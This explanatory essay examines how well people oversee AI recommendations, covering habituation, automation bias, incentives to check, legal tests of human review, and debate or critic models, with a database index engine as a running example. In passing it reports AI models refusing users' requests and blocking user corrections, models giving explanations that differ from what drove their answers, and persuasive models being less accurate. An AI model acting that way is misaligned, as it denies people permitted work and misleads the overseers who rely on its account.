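Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening without consequence. The decline within Anthropic's sessions looks like habituation over an hour or so. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for habituation over seven months in the records of public software projects. They studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI coding agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews.

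These reviewers approved 27.9% of the agents' changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. They also asked for corrections half as often and left 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same period in the same projects, so the reviewers had not become more lenient overall.

Improvements in the agents' code could also explain the rise in approvals. Yu and colleagues can't rule this out, because all the main agents received updates during the period and the researchers had no measure of code quality. They consider the fall in comments more consistent with habituation, but better code also gives reviewers less to comment on. Their best evidence for habituation is that approval rose with the number of agent changes a person had reviewed and hardly at all with the calendar date. Better agents should have affected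 new and experienced reviewers alike. But the two explanations are hard to separate statistically, because each person's fiftieth review comes later than their tenth.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) used simple measures of wording to look for declining effort in the comments from the same collection of reviews, and found no sign of it. The paper suggests that the comments, with a median of 11 words, may be too short for such measures, and that the change in behaviour may be too small to detect this way. Habituation to AI-written code is therefore plausible but probably modest in these projects, where even the late reviewers approved fewer than half of the changes.

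*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, argues that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than from growing trust. This matters when a company uses past approvals to decide what to automate.

The shop's administrator sees a few proposals a week, so habituation within a single session is unlikely. Habituation over a year is more of a concern, because good proposals come in long runs. If one proposal in 100 is bad, the chance that 20 in a row are all good is about 82%.

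### Automation bias and anchoring

Habituation takes repetition, but automation bias can affect the first recommendation a person sees. This bias may not be specific to software. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels.

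Automation bias also affects people when the software reports nothing. In another study in the review, ten breast-screening readers examined the same mammograms with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The *EduPanel* experts likewise caught 51% of the false positives that the researchers had planted but only 40% of the false negatives. The shop's administrator faces the same difficulty with a missing warning about slower orders, which, unlike a bad index, does not appear on the screen.

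*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people are more likely to defer to an algorithm when its output is harder to check independently. Administrators may therefore defer too readily to what-if estimates, which they cannot confirm by looking at the table.

Anchoring is a narrower effect, in which a person's judgement shifts towards the first answer or number they see. An administrator who reads the engine's forecast of "29% less work" may lower the figure to 20% after finding a weakness in the evidence, even though they would have estimated 5% from the same evidence if they hadn't seen the forecast.

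In the last block of heart sounds, participants who formed their own judgement first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. If anchoring were the main cause of the errors, the participants who judged first should have done better, because they began without an anchor. Each group had only 24 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but its direction is evidence against that explanation. Some participants evidently reached the right answer on their own and then changed it.

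### Doubt about one's own judgement

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively explain this by suggesting that participants who judged first may have thought their own performance was getting worse as they disagreed with the system more often. These participants became less confident in their unassisted answers as the system deteriorated, although those answers were no less accurate than before. Their confidence had clearly dropped by the third block, but their trust in the system did not clearly fall until the fourth.

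That conclusion was less foolish than it sounds. Take a physician who is right 80% of the time and believes that the system is right 96% of the time, with independent errors. When the two disagree about whether a sound is normal, exactly one of them is right, and the probability that it is the system is

$$\frac{0.96 \times 0.20}{0.96 \times 0.20 + 0.04 \times 0.80} \approx 86\%$$

The physician should therefore usually defer when the two disagree. But if the system's real accuracy has fallen to 50%, it is right in only 20% of disagreements, and the physician should almost always keep their own answer. Participants who deferred were reasonably relying on what the researchers had told them, but that information was no longer true. At these accuracies, disagreements should have risen from about 22% of cases to 50%, which was a clue that the system had become less accurate, but few participants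 drew the right conclusion from it.

When a vendor advertises high accuracy, a bad forecast for one index looks to the administrator like a gap in their own understanding, especially if the engine has searched thousands of alternatives and the administrator has considered only two.

People evidently reject good advice as well as accept bad advice, as the heart-sound participants did in their first and last blocks. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident about their own information. They also put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult cases, compared with 74% for those without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical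 would probably lead them to accept less bad advice but reject more good advice.

### Time pressure and unreadable proposals

Some reviewers know they are not checking closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents. Of these, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code the agents produce, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running commands or reading sensitive files, without close review.

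Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code, 61% often approved some actions without close review, not clearly different from the 67% among everyone else. The share was higher among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents (70%) than among those who did not (43%). This association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might have mattered if heavier users both heard of more incidents and approved more carelessly. The figures come from people's own accounts of their habits, so they cannot show how many bad actions got through. The researchers recruited these volunteers mainly through social media and a paid survey platform.

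Extra time would not help if the proposal lacks the information a reviewer needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with AI agents and users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a script called `setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

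The shop's administrator has the same problem with a page that shows only the `CREATE INDEX` command and an impact label. They could study it for an hour without learning that the new index will lead the optimiser to a slow plan. An administrator with the full record might discover this in ten minutes, but not if 30 other proposals are waiting and someone is asking why the website is slow. A company can't tell from a low catch rate whether its reviewers lack information or time, and the two problems call for different changes.

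### When checking does not pay

Even an attentive reviewer with enough time may have little reason to check. Let $p$ be the chance that a proposal is bad, $d$ the chance that a check would reveal this, $L$ the loss if the bad proposal goes ahead, and $k$ the cost of the check. Checking pays only if

$$p \times d \times L > k$$

Suppose 1% of the engine's proposals are bad, a check finds half of the bad ones, a bad index costs $2,000 in lost orders and repair work, and a check takes $25 of the administrator's time. The expected benefit of a check is $0.01 \times 0.5 \times \$2{,}000 = \$10$, so each check loses $15 on average. The shop would do better to approve everything and accept an occasional bad index. At these costs, checking starts to pay when more than 2.5% of proposals are bad. If 10% are bad, as tests of a conventional index advisor suggested, a check is worth $100 and the administrator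 should do it.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, extends this reasoning to the question of how long to check. In his model, a reviewer who searches for $V$ minutes finds an existing defect with probability $1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the average time it takes to find one. If a defect costs $c$ minutes of work when it gets through and $R$ minutes to repair when the reviewer finds it, the best checking time is

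$$V^* = \kappa \ln\frac{p}{p_0}, \qquad p_0 = \frac{\kappa}{c - R}$$

and zero if $p$ is below $p_0$. Lijo's example uses 5 minutes for $\kappa$, 10 hours for $c$ and 10 minutes for $R$, which makes $p_0$ about 0.85%. When 10% of proposals are bad, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each and will catch 92% of the bad ones. When 1% are bad, the reviewer should spend only 50 seconds and will catch 15%.

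A reviewer's catch rate therefore depends on how often the engine makes bad proposals. In this model, the same sensible reviewer catches most of the bad proposals from a poor engine but few of those from a good one. In both cases, about 0.85% of all proposals are bad and get approved, so cutting the engine's share of bad proposals from 10% to 1% makes the review faster but the database no safer. A company that finds a low catch rate needs to know how common bad proposals are before it blames the reviewer.

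In this model, an administrator who thinks that 1% of the proposals are bad when the true figure is 10% will spend 50 seconds on each and miss 85% of the bad ones. The review looks more than 11 minutes faster, but it takes an average of 33.5 minutes more per proposal once the extra defects are counted. Lijo tested this prediction on an AI reviewer, not on people. When he told it that errors in drafts were a tenth as common as they really were, it checked 7 fewer of each draft's 9 figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the drafts, up from none.

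There is some evidence that people also weigh effort against benefit in this way. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when a bonus gave them more reason to do the task properly, and concluded that over-reliance is at least partly a strategic choice. Strategic choice is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the physicians who gave up correct answers had already worked them out.

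Reviewers may also be more likely to miss an error when errors are rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where losses are high, cites research showing that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often. If the same is true of reviewers here, improving the engine reduces $d$ as well as $p$, and the value of a check falls faster than the error rate.

Paying reviewers for correct decisions is a weak way to encourage checking. A check changes the outcome only when the proposal is bad (probability $p$) and the reviewer finds the fault (probability $d$), so it raises the chance of earning a bonus by $p \times d$. To make a $25 check worthwhile when $d$ is 50%, the bonus for each correct decision would have to be $500 if 10% of proposals were bad, $5,000 if 1% were and $50,000 if 0.1% were. A reviewer who approved everything would also collect nearly all of these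 bonuses.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that the problem is general. If pay depends only on how accurate the results are, the payment needed to sustain any given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer. More elaborate bonus schemes can slow this growth but not stop it. The proof assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort, whereas most administrators care about more than that. But the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of earlier research on the same paradox, warns that professional norms alone won't keep reviewers attentive when an AI rarely fails.

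The calculation also depends on who bears the loss. Suppose again that one proposal in ten is bad and that a bad index loses the shop $2,000, so that a check is worth $100 to the shop. If a bad index causes the administrator only $200 worth of trouble, the same check is worth $10 to them. It still takes them $25 worth of effort, so they have a personal reason to skip a check that the shop would want.

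*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) argues that computer users who ignore security warnings are often behaving rationally, because following the advice burdens them more than the direct losses it would prevent. Similarly, an administrator who approves a bad index may never feel its effects, which fall on warehouse staff who wait longer for their lists, customers who give up on their orders, and developers who spend a day looking for the fault in their own code. Recording the administrator's name with the approval gives them a larger share of the loss only if someone traces the slow orders back to the index.

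## Can a person meaningfully approve what they cannot fully check?

Better incentives help only if the administrator can check the engine's work. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that for many uses of AI, a person cannot check the output without redoing the work the AI was meant to save. They write about policing, where official guidance commonly relies on a person to review AI output before anyone acts on it. They consider this safeguard incoherent for many tasks that police forces may soon give to AI.

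### The case against approval

Their argument has four premises:

1. An organisation adopts an AI system to save its staff analytical work.
2. To find an error in the system's analysis, a reviewer must already know the correct analysis or work it out independently.
3. If the reviewer already knows it, the organisation did not need the system.
4. If the reviewer has to work it out, the system has saved no work.

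The organisation can therefore save labour only to the extent that it reduces checking. If it keeps those savings and the reviewer still approves the output, the approval does not verify the output.

Suppose a detective asks a language model to summarise a 400-page case file. The two-page summary is fluent and sensible, but it may have left out a witness who contradicts the others. To find out, the detective has to read the file, and could then write the summary with little more effort. A detective who signs the summary without reading the file has confirmed only that it looks plausible. The model's explanation of its reasoning would not help much. Relins and Birks cite research showing that the reasons a model gives often differ from the factors that determined its answer.

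Relins and Birks direct this argument at general-purpose AI, meaning large language models and any product built on one, when it is used to summarise documents, combine evidence or write assessments. They exempt narrow tools, such as a program that reports how closely two photographs of faces match. Researchers can measure the program's error rate on that one task, and the officer using it doesn't have to check its workings. The officer decides what the match means given everything else known about the case.

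The shop's engine fits neither category neatly. A conventional index advisor is a narrow tool, but perhaps nobody has measured its error rate on the shop's own database. An engine that asks GPT-5 for indexes counts as general-purpose AI, because Relins and Birks classify a product by the model inside it, even if its task is narrow. Yet its output is a line or two of code that the shop can test. For an index, the type of AI matters less than whether the second premise is true. The shop can find fault with a proposal, or limit its harm, in several ways without repeating the analysis behind it.

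### When checking costs less than producing

Few people could quickly find the two prime numbers whose product is 8,051, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm the answer. Choosing indexes is partly like this. The engine has to search a vast number of possible sets, but the administrator can check the proposed set by building it on a copy of the database, replaying a day's queries and comparing the times. This test can expose a bad what-if estimate even if the administrator doesn't know why it is wrong.

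A successful test shows that the index improves on the present design, but not that it is the best one available. Proving that would mean repeating the search. The shop does not need this proof, since it benefits from any index that makes the database faster with acceptable trade-offs.

Some recommendations cannot be tested easily. Suppose an engine that analyses cloud costs recommends that the shop commit to paying for 40 servers for three years in return for a discount. Whether this saves money depends on how many servers the shop will need in the third year. The administrator can only make a separate forecast or trust the engine's, which is the choice that Relins and Birks describe.

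A proposal can also pass a test and still be bad. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study by Rein in which AI models wrote programs for tasks chosen because automatic tests could check the results. Many programs that passed were still unfit for use. Similarly, an index could speed up every query in the replay but make the nightly backup overrun, and the replay would miss this if it didn't include the backup.

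How much work it takes to check a written analysis depends on the type of error. If the summary gives a page number for every statement, the detective can look up a suspicious one in a minute. But if the summary leaves out a witness, the detective has to read the file to find the omission. The second premise is therefore much more plausible for omissions than for false statements.

The detective's department could save work by checking only a sample of summaries against the files. But if 20 randomly chosen summaries are all correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%, because a system with that error rate would pass the check about 5% of the time ($0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$). Sampling gives a rough estimate of the system's reliability but leaves the other summaries unchecked.

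Reviewers may also redo the work when an easier check would do. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which people who were supposed to oversee an AI grading system redid the grading themselves.

### Judging what the engine cannot see

Suppose the shop will move its orders to a new database on Friday. The migration does not appear in the query statistics, so the engine proposes an index on a table that is about to disappear. The administrator can correctly reject the proposal in ten seconds, even if the engine's forecast is perfect. Relins and Birks accept this division of labour for narrow tools, where the person contributes context and leaves the calculation to the software.

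An administrator's knowledge of the company's plans offers no protection when the error is in the calculation itself. Even in a week with no migration, the optimiser may have underestimated a row count, so that the new index will lead it to choose a slow nested-loop join. Approval then means that the administrator knows of no outside reason to refuse. That is useful to record, but a colleague could easily mistake it for confirmation of the forecast. The approval record could make the difference clear by listing what the administrator checked and what they accepted on trust.

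The reviewer's advantage may also shrink with time. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people evaluate answers from AI, reanalyses earlier experiments that had encouraging results. It attributes those results partly to knowledge that the people had and the models lacked, an advantage likely to shrink as models improve.

### Limiting the exposure

A reviewer who cannot tell whether a proposal is good can still insist on a small, reversible trial. Suppose the engine recommends smaller machines for the shop's 20 identical web servers. The administrator approves the change for one server for three days. If the smaller machine cannot handle the load, about a twentieth of visitors have a slow website until the administrator restores the old size.

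Let $b$ be the chance that the proposal is bad, $L$ the loss if the shop applies a bad proposal everywhere, $s$ the share of that loss that the trial risks, and $d$ the chance that the trial reveals the problem. The expected loss with a trial is

$$b L \,(d s + 1 - d)$$

If $b$ is 10%, $L$ is $2,000, $s$ is one twentieth and $d$ is 80%, the expected loss falls from $200 to $48. The administrator can achieve this without forming an opinion on whether the smaller machines are adequate. If the trial has only a 20% chance of revealing the problem, the expected loss is still $162.

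A trial therefore works badly when the harm is rare. Suppose the engine recommends removing a standby server that takes over when the main database server fails. The shop switches the standby off for a month, everything runs normally, and the bill falls. If the main server fails once every three years on average, it had only about a 3% chance of failing that month. The administrator needs to know what the standby is for to recognise that the trial is almost no evidence that removing it is safe. A trial also doesn't help if the change can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of some data.

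The administrator can usually test a proposed index change, check it against the company's plans and reverse it. The detective may be able to do none of these things with the summary. No automatic test reveals the missing witness, the detective has no separate knowledge of what the file contains, and nobody can run a small trial of a decision about whether a child is safe at home. Relins and Birks recommend that police pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have developed ways to evaluate it for specific tasks. A pause would be excessive for index tuning, but their argument applies to the parts of any proposal that nobody can test or reverse.

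### Help from AI critics and debaters

If reviewers can't check a proposal by themselves, another AI system might help them. One method is debate, in which two systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. Proponents hope that a false claim is easier to recognise once an opponent has pointed out what is wrong with it.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), judges answered difficult questions about a passage they had not read, relying on arguments and short quotations from people who had. When two debaters argued for opposing answers, the judges were right 84% of the time. When a single adviser argued for one answer, and that answer was wrong in half the cases, the judges were right 74% of the time. Khan and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with language models as the debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to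 More Truthful Answers*. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the passage nor a debate.

These are large gains for judges who lacked the information to answer alone. The judges could rely on the quotations because software checked them against the passage. The equivalent for an index would be two systems arguing from measured row counts and execution times. If their only evidence is an estimate from the same faulty optimiser, both systems will argue from the same error.

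The experiments also asked judges to choose between one right and one wrong answer, whereas most of a good engine's proposals are sound. Suppose 10 of 100 proposals are bad, and debate lets the administrator judge both good and bad proposals with 84% accuracy. The administrator would stop about eight bad proposals and reject about 14 good ones, making 84 correct decisions. Approving everything would be correct 90 times. Debate could still be worthwhile, since a bad index may do far more harm than a good one does good, but high accuracy at choosing between a right and a wrong answer does not show that it would be.

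*Confirmation bias* reports two experiments closer to this situation, in which people knew that the model was usually but not always right. The methods tested brought no overall advantage, although in the first experiment arguments for both answers helped people when the model was wrong. In the second, people became more confident in the model's answers after searching online, even when those answers were wrong. *Confirmation bias* therefore recommends comparing any method of review with simply accepting the model's answer.

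AI critiques that point out possible faults have shown some promise for code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes a language model that OpenAI trained to criticise programs. On programs with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time, but the model also reported faults that did not exist. In the experiment, people working with the model found about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so their main contribution was to reject false alarms.

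A critic can mislead as well as help. Relins and Birks cite an experiment with 19 language models and nearly 77,000 people in which the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The shop should therefore choose a critic for its record of finding real faults, which the shop can measure, and ask the critic for evidence that the administrator can look up.

### Does the pair do better than either alone?

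Schlicker and colleagues, who ran the heart-sound experiment, offer two criteria for successful oversight. The first is that the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, and the second is that they do no worse than the person alone. After the AI began to fail, participants met the first criterion but not the second.

An administrator who approves everything can never meet the first criterion, because the database receives the same changes it would have received without a reviewer. But they easily meet the second if the engine is better than they are at choosing indexes. The second criterion can still show whether adopting the engine has made decisions worse, but it can't detect rubber-stamping.

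To apply the first criterion to an approval gate, a company has to count the cost of rejecting good proposals. Let $b$ be the share of proposals that are bad, $c$ the catch rate, $f$ the share of good proposals that the reviewer rejects, $L$ the loss from a bad proposal and $G$ the gain from a good one. Ignoring the reviewer's time, review improves on the engine alone only if

$$b\,c\,L > (1-b)\,f\,G$$

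At the *EduPanel* experts' rates (44% for $c$ and 10% for $f$) and with 10% bad proposals, an administrator would improve on the engine only if a bad index harmed the shop more than about twice as much as a good one helped it. That seems likely for an index that might halt orders and unlikely for one on a small, rarely used table.

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments to find out how often pairs succeed. They measured differences in standard deviations, the usual unit for comparing results from different tasks. Pairs did better than people alone by 0.63 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two partners by 0.23. The result depended heavily on which partner was stronger:

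| Stronger partner alone | Results | Pair compared with person alone | Pair compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 249 | +0.74 | −0.53 |
| Person | 121 | +0.40 | +2.20 |

When the AI was stronger, adding a person usually made the results worse than the AI's alone. When the person was stronger, the pair did better than either partner alone, possibly because a stronger partner is better at judging when to accept the other's answer. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and those from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall loss or gain compared with the better partner.

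Index engines will often be better than the administrator at choosing among thousands of candidates, so the administrator should not expect to improve the average proposal by second-guessing the engine's calculations. A reviewer is more likely to meet the first criterion by using information the engine lacks or by stopping the few proposals that could do serious damage. An average over many tasks is weak evidence of how well a reviewer does either.

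*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less frequent or less severe. Like both of Schlicker and colleagues' criteria, this definition requires a company to measure how the engine and its reviewers perform together. An accuracy figure for the engine and a training certificate for the administrator would not be enough.

### Legal tests of human involvement

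Most of the law on human review concerns decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job, and does not apply to ordinary database tuning. But courts and regulators have had to decide when a person's approval counts, and their answers are useful to a company examining its own approval gate.

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this question in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA. EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score can itself be the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the lender could say that its employee had made the decision, the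 scoring company could say that the lender had, and the applicant would lose the law's protection.

By the same reasoning, a company cannot make an engine's output a recommendation just by calling it one. If the administrator nearly always creates the indexes the engine proposes, the engine is in practice choosing them. The ruling has no legal force here, because choosing an index is not a decision about a person.

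Colorado goes further in specifying what a reviewer must do. The state's attorney general adopted rules on 19 November 2026 for a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter article for recruiters, describes how they apply to hiring. If a manager sees a candidate's AI score before or during the decision, the rules presume that the score influenced it. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the manager:

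- independently reviewed substantial information other than the AI output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority and expertise to reach a separate conclusion

A manager who interviews every candidate and reads their work samples could probably rebut the presumption, but one who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else could not. The shop's administrator would fail a similar test if they saw only the script and the impact label, because the engine produces both.

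An employer can also offer evidence that it has decided against the AI's output. This is a weaker test, because a reviewer could produce such evidence by rejecting a few proposals at random. The rules are stricter when a rejected candidate asks for a human review. AI may not assist that reviewer at all, which would rule out the critics and debaters described above.

The rules' practical effect is uncertain. According to Staney, they are not yet final, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies have 60 days to correct a violation. A court order in a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI has suspended enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules on xAI's request to block the law. The presumption determines whether the law covers a tool, not whether an employer has discriminated.

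The law would not cover the shop's engine in any case, because the Colorado General Assembly limited it to technology that helps make decisions about individuals and expressly excluded databases and data storage. The orders table contains customers' personal data, but an index on that table is not used to make decisions about them.

California's rules, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, have a shorter test. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) says that a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If a business meets all three conditions, its system falls outside the rules on automated decisions. In Colorado, a tool that only guides or assists a decision can still be covered.

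The EU's AI Act is the most relevant of these laws to industrial plant. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity.

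The Act's 2024 text gives, as examples of this category, systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. An engine that recommends cheaper pump settings to a water company would probably fall outside the category unless its failure could endanger people or property. An index advisor for the same company's database would fall outside it unless the database served a safety function.

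The EU postponed these obligations in July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026).

How regulators will test compliance is still open. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) compares two approaches. A regulator could use a checklist to confirm that the reviewer has had training and that there is a stop button. Or it could watch reviewers at work and measure whether they notice wrong outputs and override them correctly, which would produce a catch rate that a checklist would not. A checklist is cheaper, but the physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course and still followed flawed advice would have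 passed the training item.

### Who takes the blame

A reviewer who can't meet any of these tests may still be held responsible when something goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, much as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes how this can happen when organisations transfer the work of judging evidence to AI systems but leave accountability with people, who may lack the time, evidence or authority to question the result.

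Reviewers can also be penalised for doing their job properly. The opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) argues that the AI Act requires a person who can override the system, yet AI systems penalise that person. Its examples include models that refuse users' requests, and models that assess whether a user's corrections are acceptable and leave the user no option but to start over. Employers can discourage careful review too. An administrator who delays 20 good indexes to find one bad one may have to explain the delays, while nobody notices the slowdown that the review prevented.

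*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* cites four conditions for overseeing an AI system effectively: the power to change what happens, access to the relevant knowledge, enough self-control to do the work, and the right intentions. These conditions also help show when blame is fair. An administrator who had the execution plans, an hour to study them and the authority to refuse, but approved the index without reading them, is largely at fault. If the screen showed only a script and 30 more proposals were waiting, the administrator lacked the necessary knowledge, and the responsibility lies mainly with whoever designed the approval gate and set the workload. The company can tell these cases apart later only if its log records the administrator's name, what they could see and how much time they had.

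## What helps reviewers catch more errors?

The easiest thing for a company to change is the number of decisions it sends to each reviewer.

### Fewer and larger decisions

Suppose the shop's administrator has an hour a week to review 30 proposals, or two minutes each, and three of the proposals are bad. If it takes five minutes on average to find a fault, as in Lijo's example, the administrator will catch about a third of the bad proposals, or one a week. Now suppose fixed rules let 25 low-risk proposals through without review. The administrator can then spend 12 minutes on each of the other five and catch 91% of the bad ones. If two of the three bad proposals are in that group, the administrator will catch an average of 1.8 a week.

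The benefit depends on how well the rules pick out bad proposals. In this example, reviewing five proposals beats reviewing all 30 only if the five include more than about 36% of the bad ones. Five chosen at random would include about 17%. If the rules also send every irreversible change to a person, the shop can at least undo the mistakes that nobody reviews. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends checking for each kind of fault with the simplest mechanism that can detect it. For example, software can check that a script contains only `CREATE INDEX`, so the administrator can consider whether the shop will still need the table next month.

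Filtering can also mislead people about what they don't see. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment in which 259 clinicians made treatment decisions. The software showed inaccurate AI predictions to some clinicians and withheld them from others. Withholding the predictions recovered part of the accuracy that clinicians lost when they saw them, but it also led to more false negatives, at least among clinicians who had not used AI before. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. If the shop's rules discard doubtful proposals, the queue should still list them, so that the administrator does not assume the orders table needs no attention.

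A company can also combine many small actions into one plan. Suppose the engine recommends replacing an old index with a better one. "Drop the old index" and "build the new index" both look reasonable as separate requests. When they are combined in a plan, the administrator can see that the old index would be dropped first, leaving customer lookups slow until the new one was ready. The drawback is that one careless approval covers every step.

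Anthropic's users rejected plans far more often than single prompts (39% against 3%), but this does not show that they judged plans better. If $b$ is the share of bad plans, $c$ the catch rate and $f$ the share of good plans that users reject, the rejection rate is

$$b\,c + (1-b)\,f$$

Users who catch 80% of bad plans and reject 5% of good ones will reject about 39% of all plans if 45% are bad. Users who reject 39% of plans at random will have the same rejection rate even if only 5% are bad. To compare how well users review plans and prompts, Anthropic would have to plant the same fault in both.

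*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) goes further in reducing the number of decisions, with a framework for checking AI-produced research that requires human judgement at only four points. A person states the claims and the conditions for accepting them before any checks run, then reviews how the software interpreted ambiguous claims, decides what to do about mismatches, and confirms who contributed what. The first step is probably the most useful for the shop, because an administrator who sets the storage limit and the largest acceptable slowdown before the engine runs can't later lower the standard to suit an attractive proposal. The researchers demonstrated their mathematical tools on two claims, which shows that the process can run but not that it helps people catch more errors.

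### Thinking first

Cognitive forcing procedures make reviewers think first, for example by having them record their own judgement before they see the machine's. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where its forms include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared forcing designs with ordinary ones in a test on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they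 saw the suggestion. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the catch rate, but people still did much worse on questions the AI got wrong than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, and the figures imply that accuracy on questions the AI got right fell from about 72% to 67%. The shop could still benefit if the harm from a bad index far outweighs the benefit of a good one.

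People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. Staff who dislike a procedure may find a way round it. For example, an administrator who has to enter a forecast before seeing the engine's can type any number.

*Who Goes First?*, a study of 19 veterinary radiologists, found a similar trade-off. Those who recorded a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether or not the AI was right. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it.

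A larger study, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), asked 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from photographs. Participants saw the AI's answer first in half of the experimental conditions and gave their own answer first in the other half. The researchers called participants "deferential" if they were never right when the AI was wrong. Showing the AI's answer first raised the share of deferential laypeople by an average of 8.4 percentage points, though this increase could be due to chance. Among physicians who also received explanations from a language model, it raised the share by 19 points.

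Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article about the published version, overstates the evidence when it concludes that physicians' ability to catch AI errors depends on thinking for themselves first. The experiment divided the physicians among eight conditions, so a difference of 19 points represents only three or four people. The "deferential" label is also a poor measure of deference, because the physicians' first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases without AI. At that accuracy, a physician who ignored the AI would still have about a three-in-four chance of misdiagnosing every case that the AI got wrong, and would then count as deferential. Final accuracy did not differ between the two orders in either group.

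The heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues had the opposite result in its last block, where physicians who judged first caught fewer errors than those who saw the AI's answer first. But the order made no difference over all four blocks combined, and the reversal could be partly due to chance.

The difference may also depend on what reviewers can do when they disagree with the AI. In the meal experiment, the AI's only mistakes were missed foods, so a participant who disagreed could look at the plate again and see the missing item. The heart-sound system gave only a label of "normal" or "abnormal" and a picture of the sound, so reviewers had no reasons to examine. *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* supports this explanation. Physicians in that experiment diagnosed most accurately when they received AI advice after making an initial diagnosis, which the researchers attributed to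 closer reading of the clinical information and more active engagement with the AI's reasoning.

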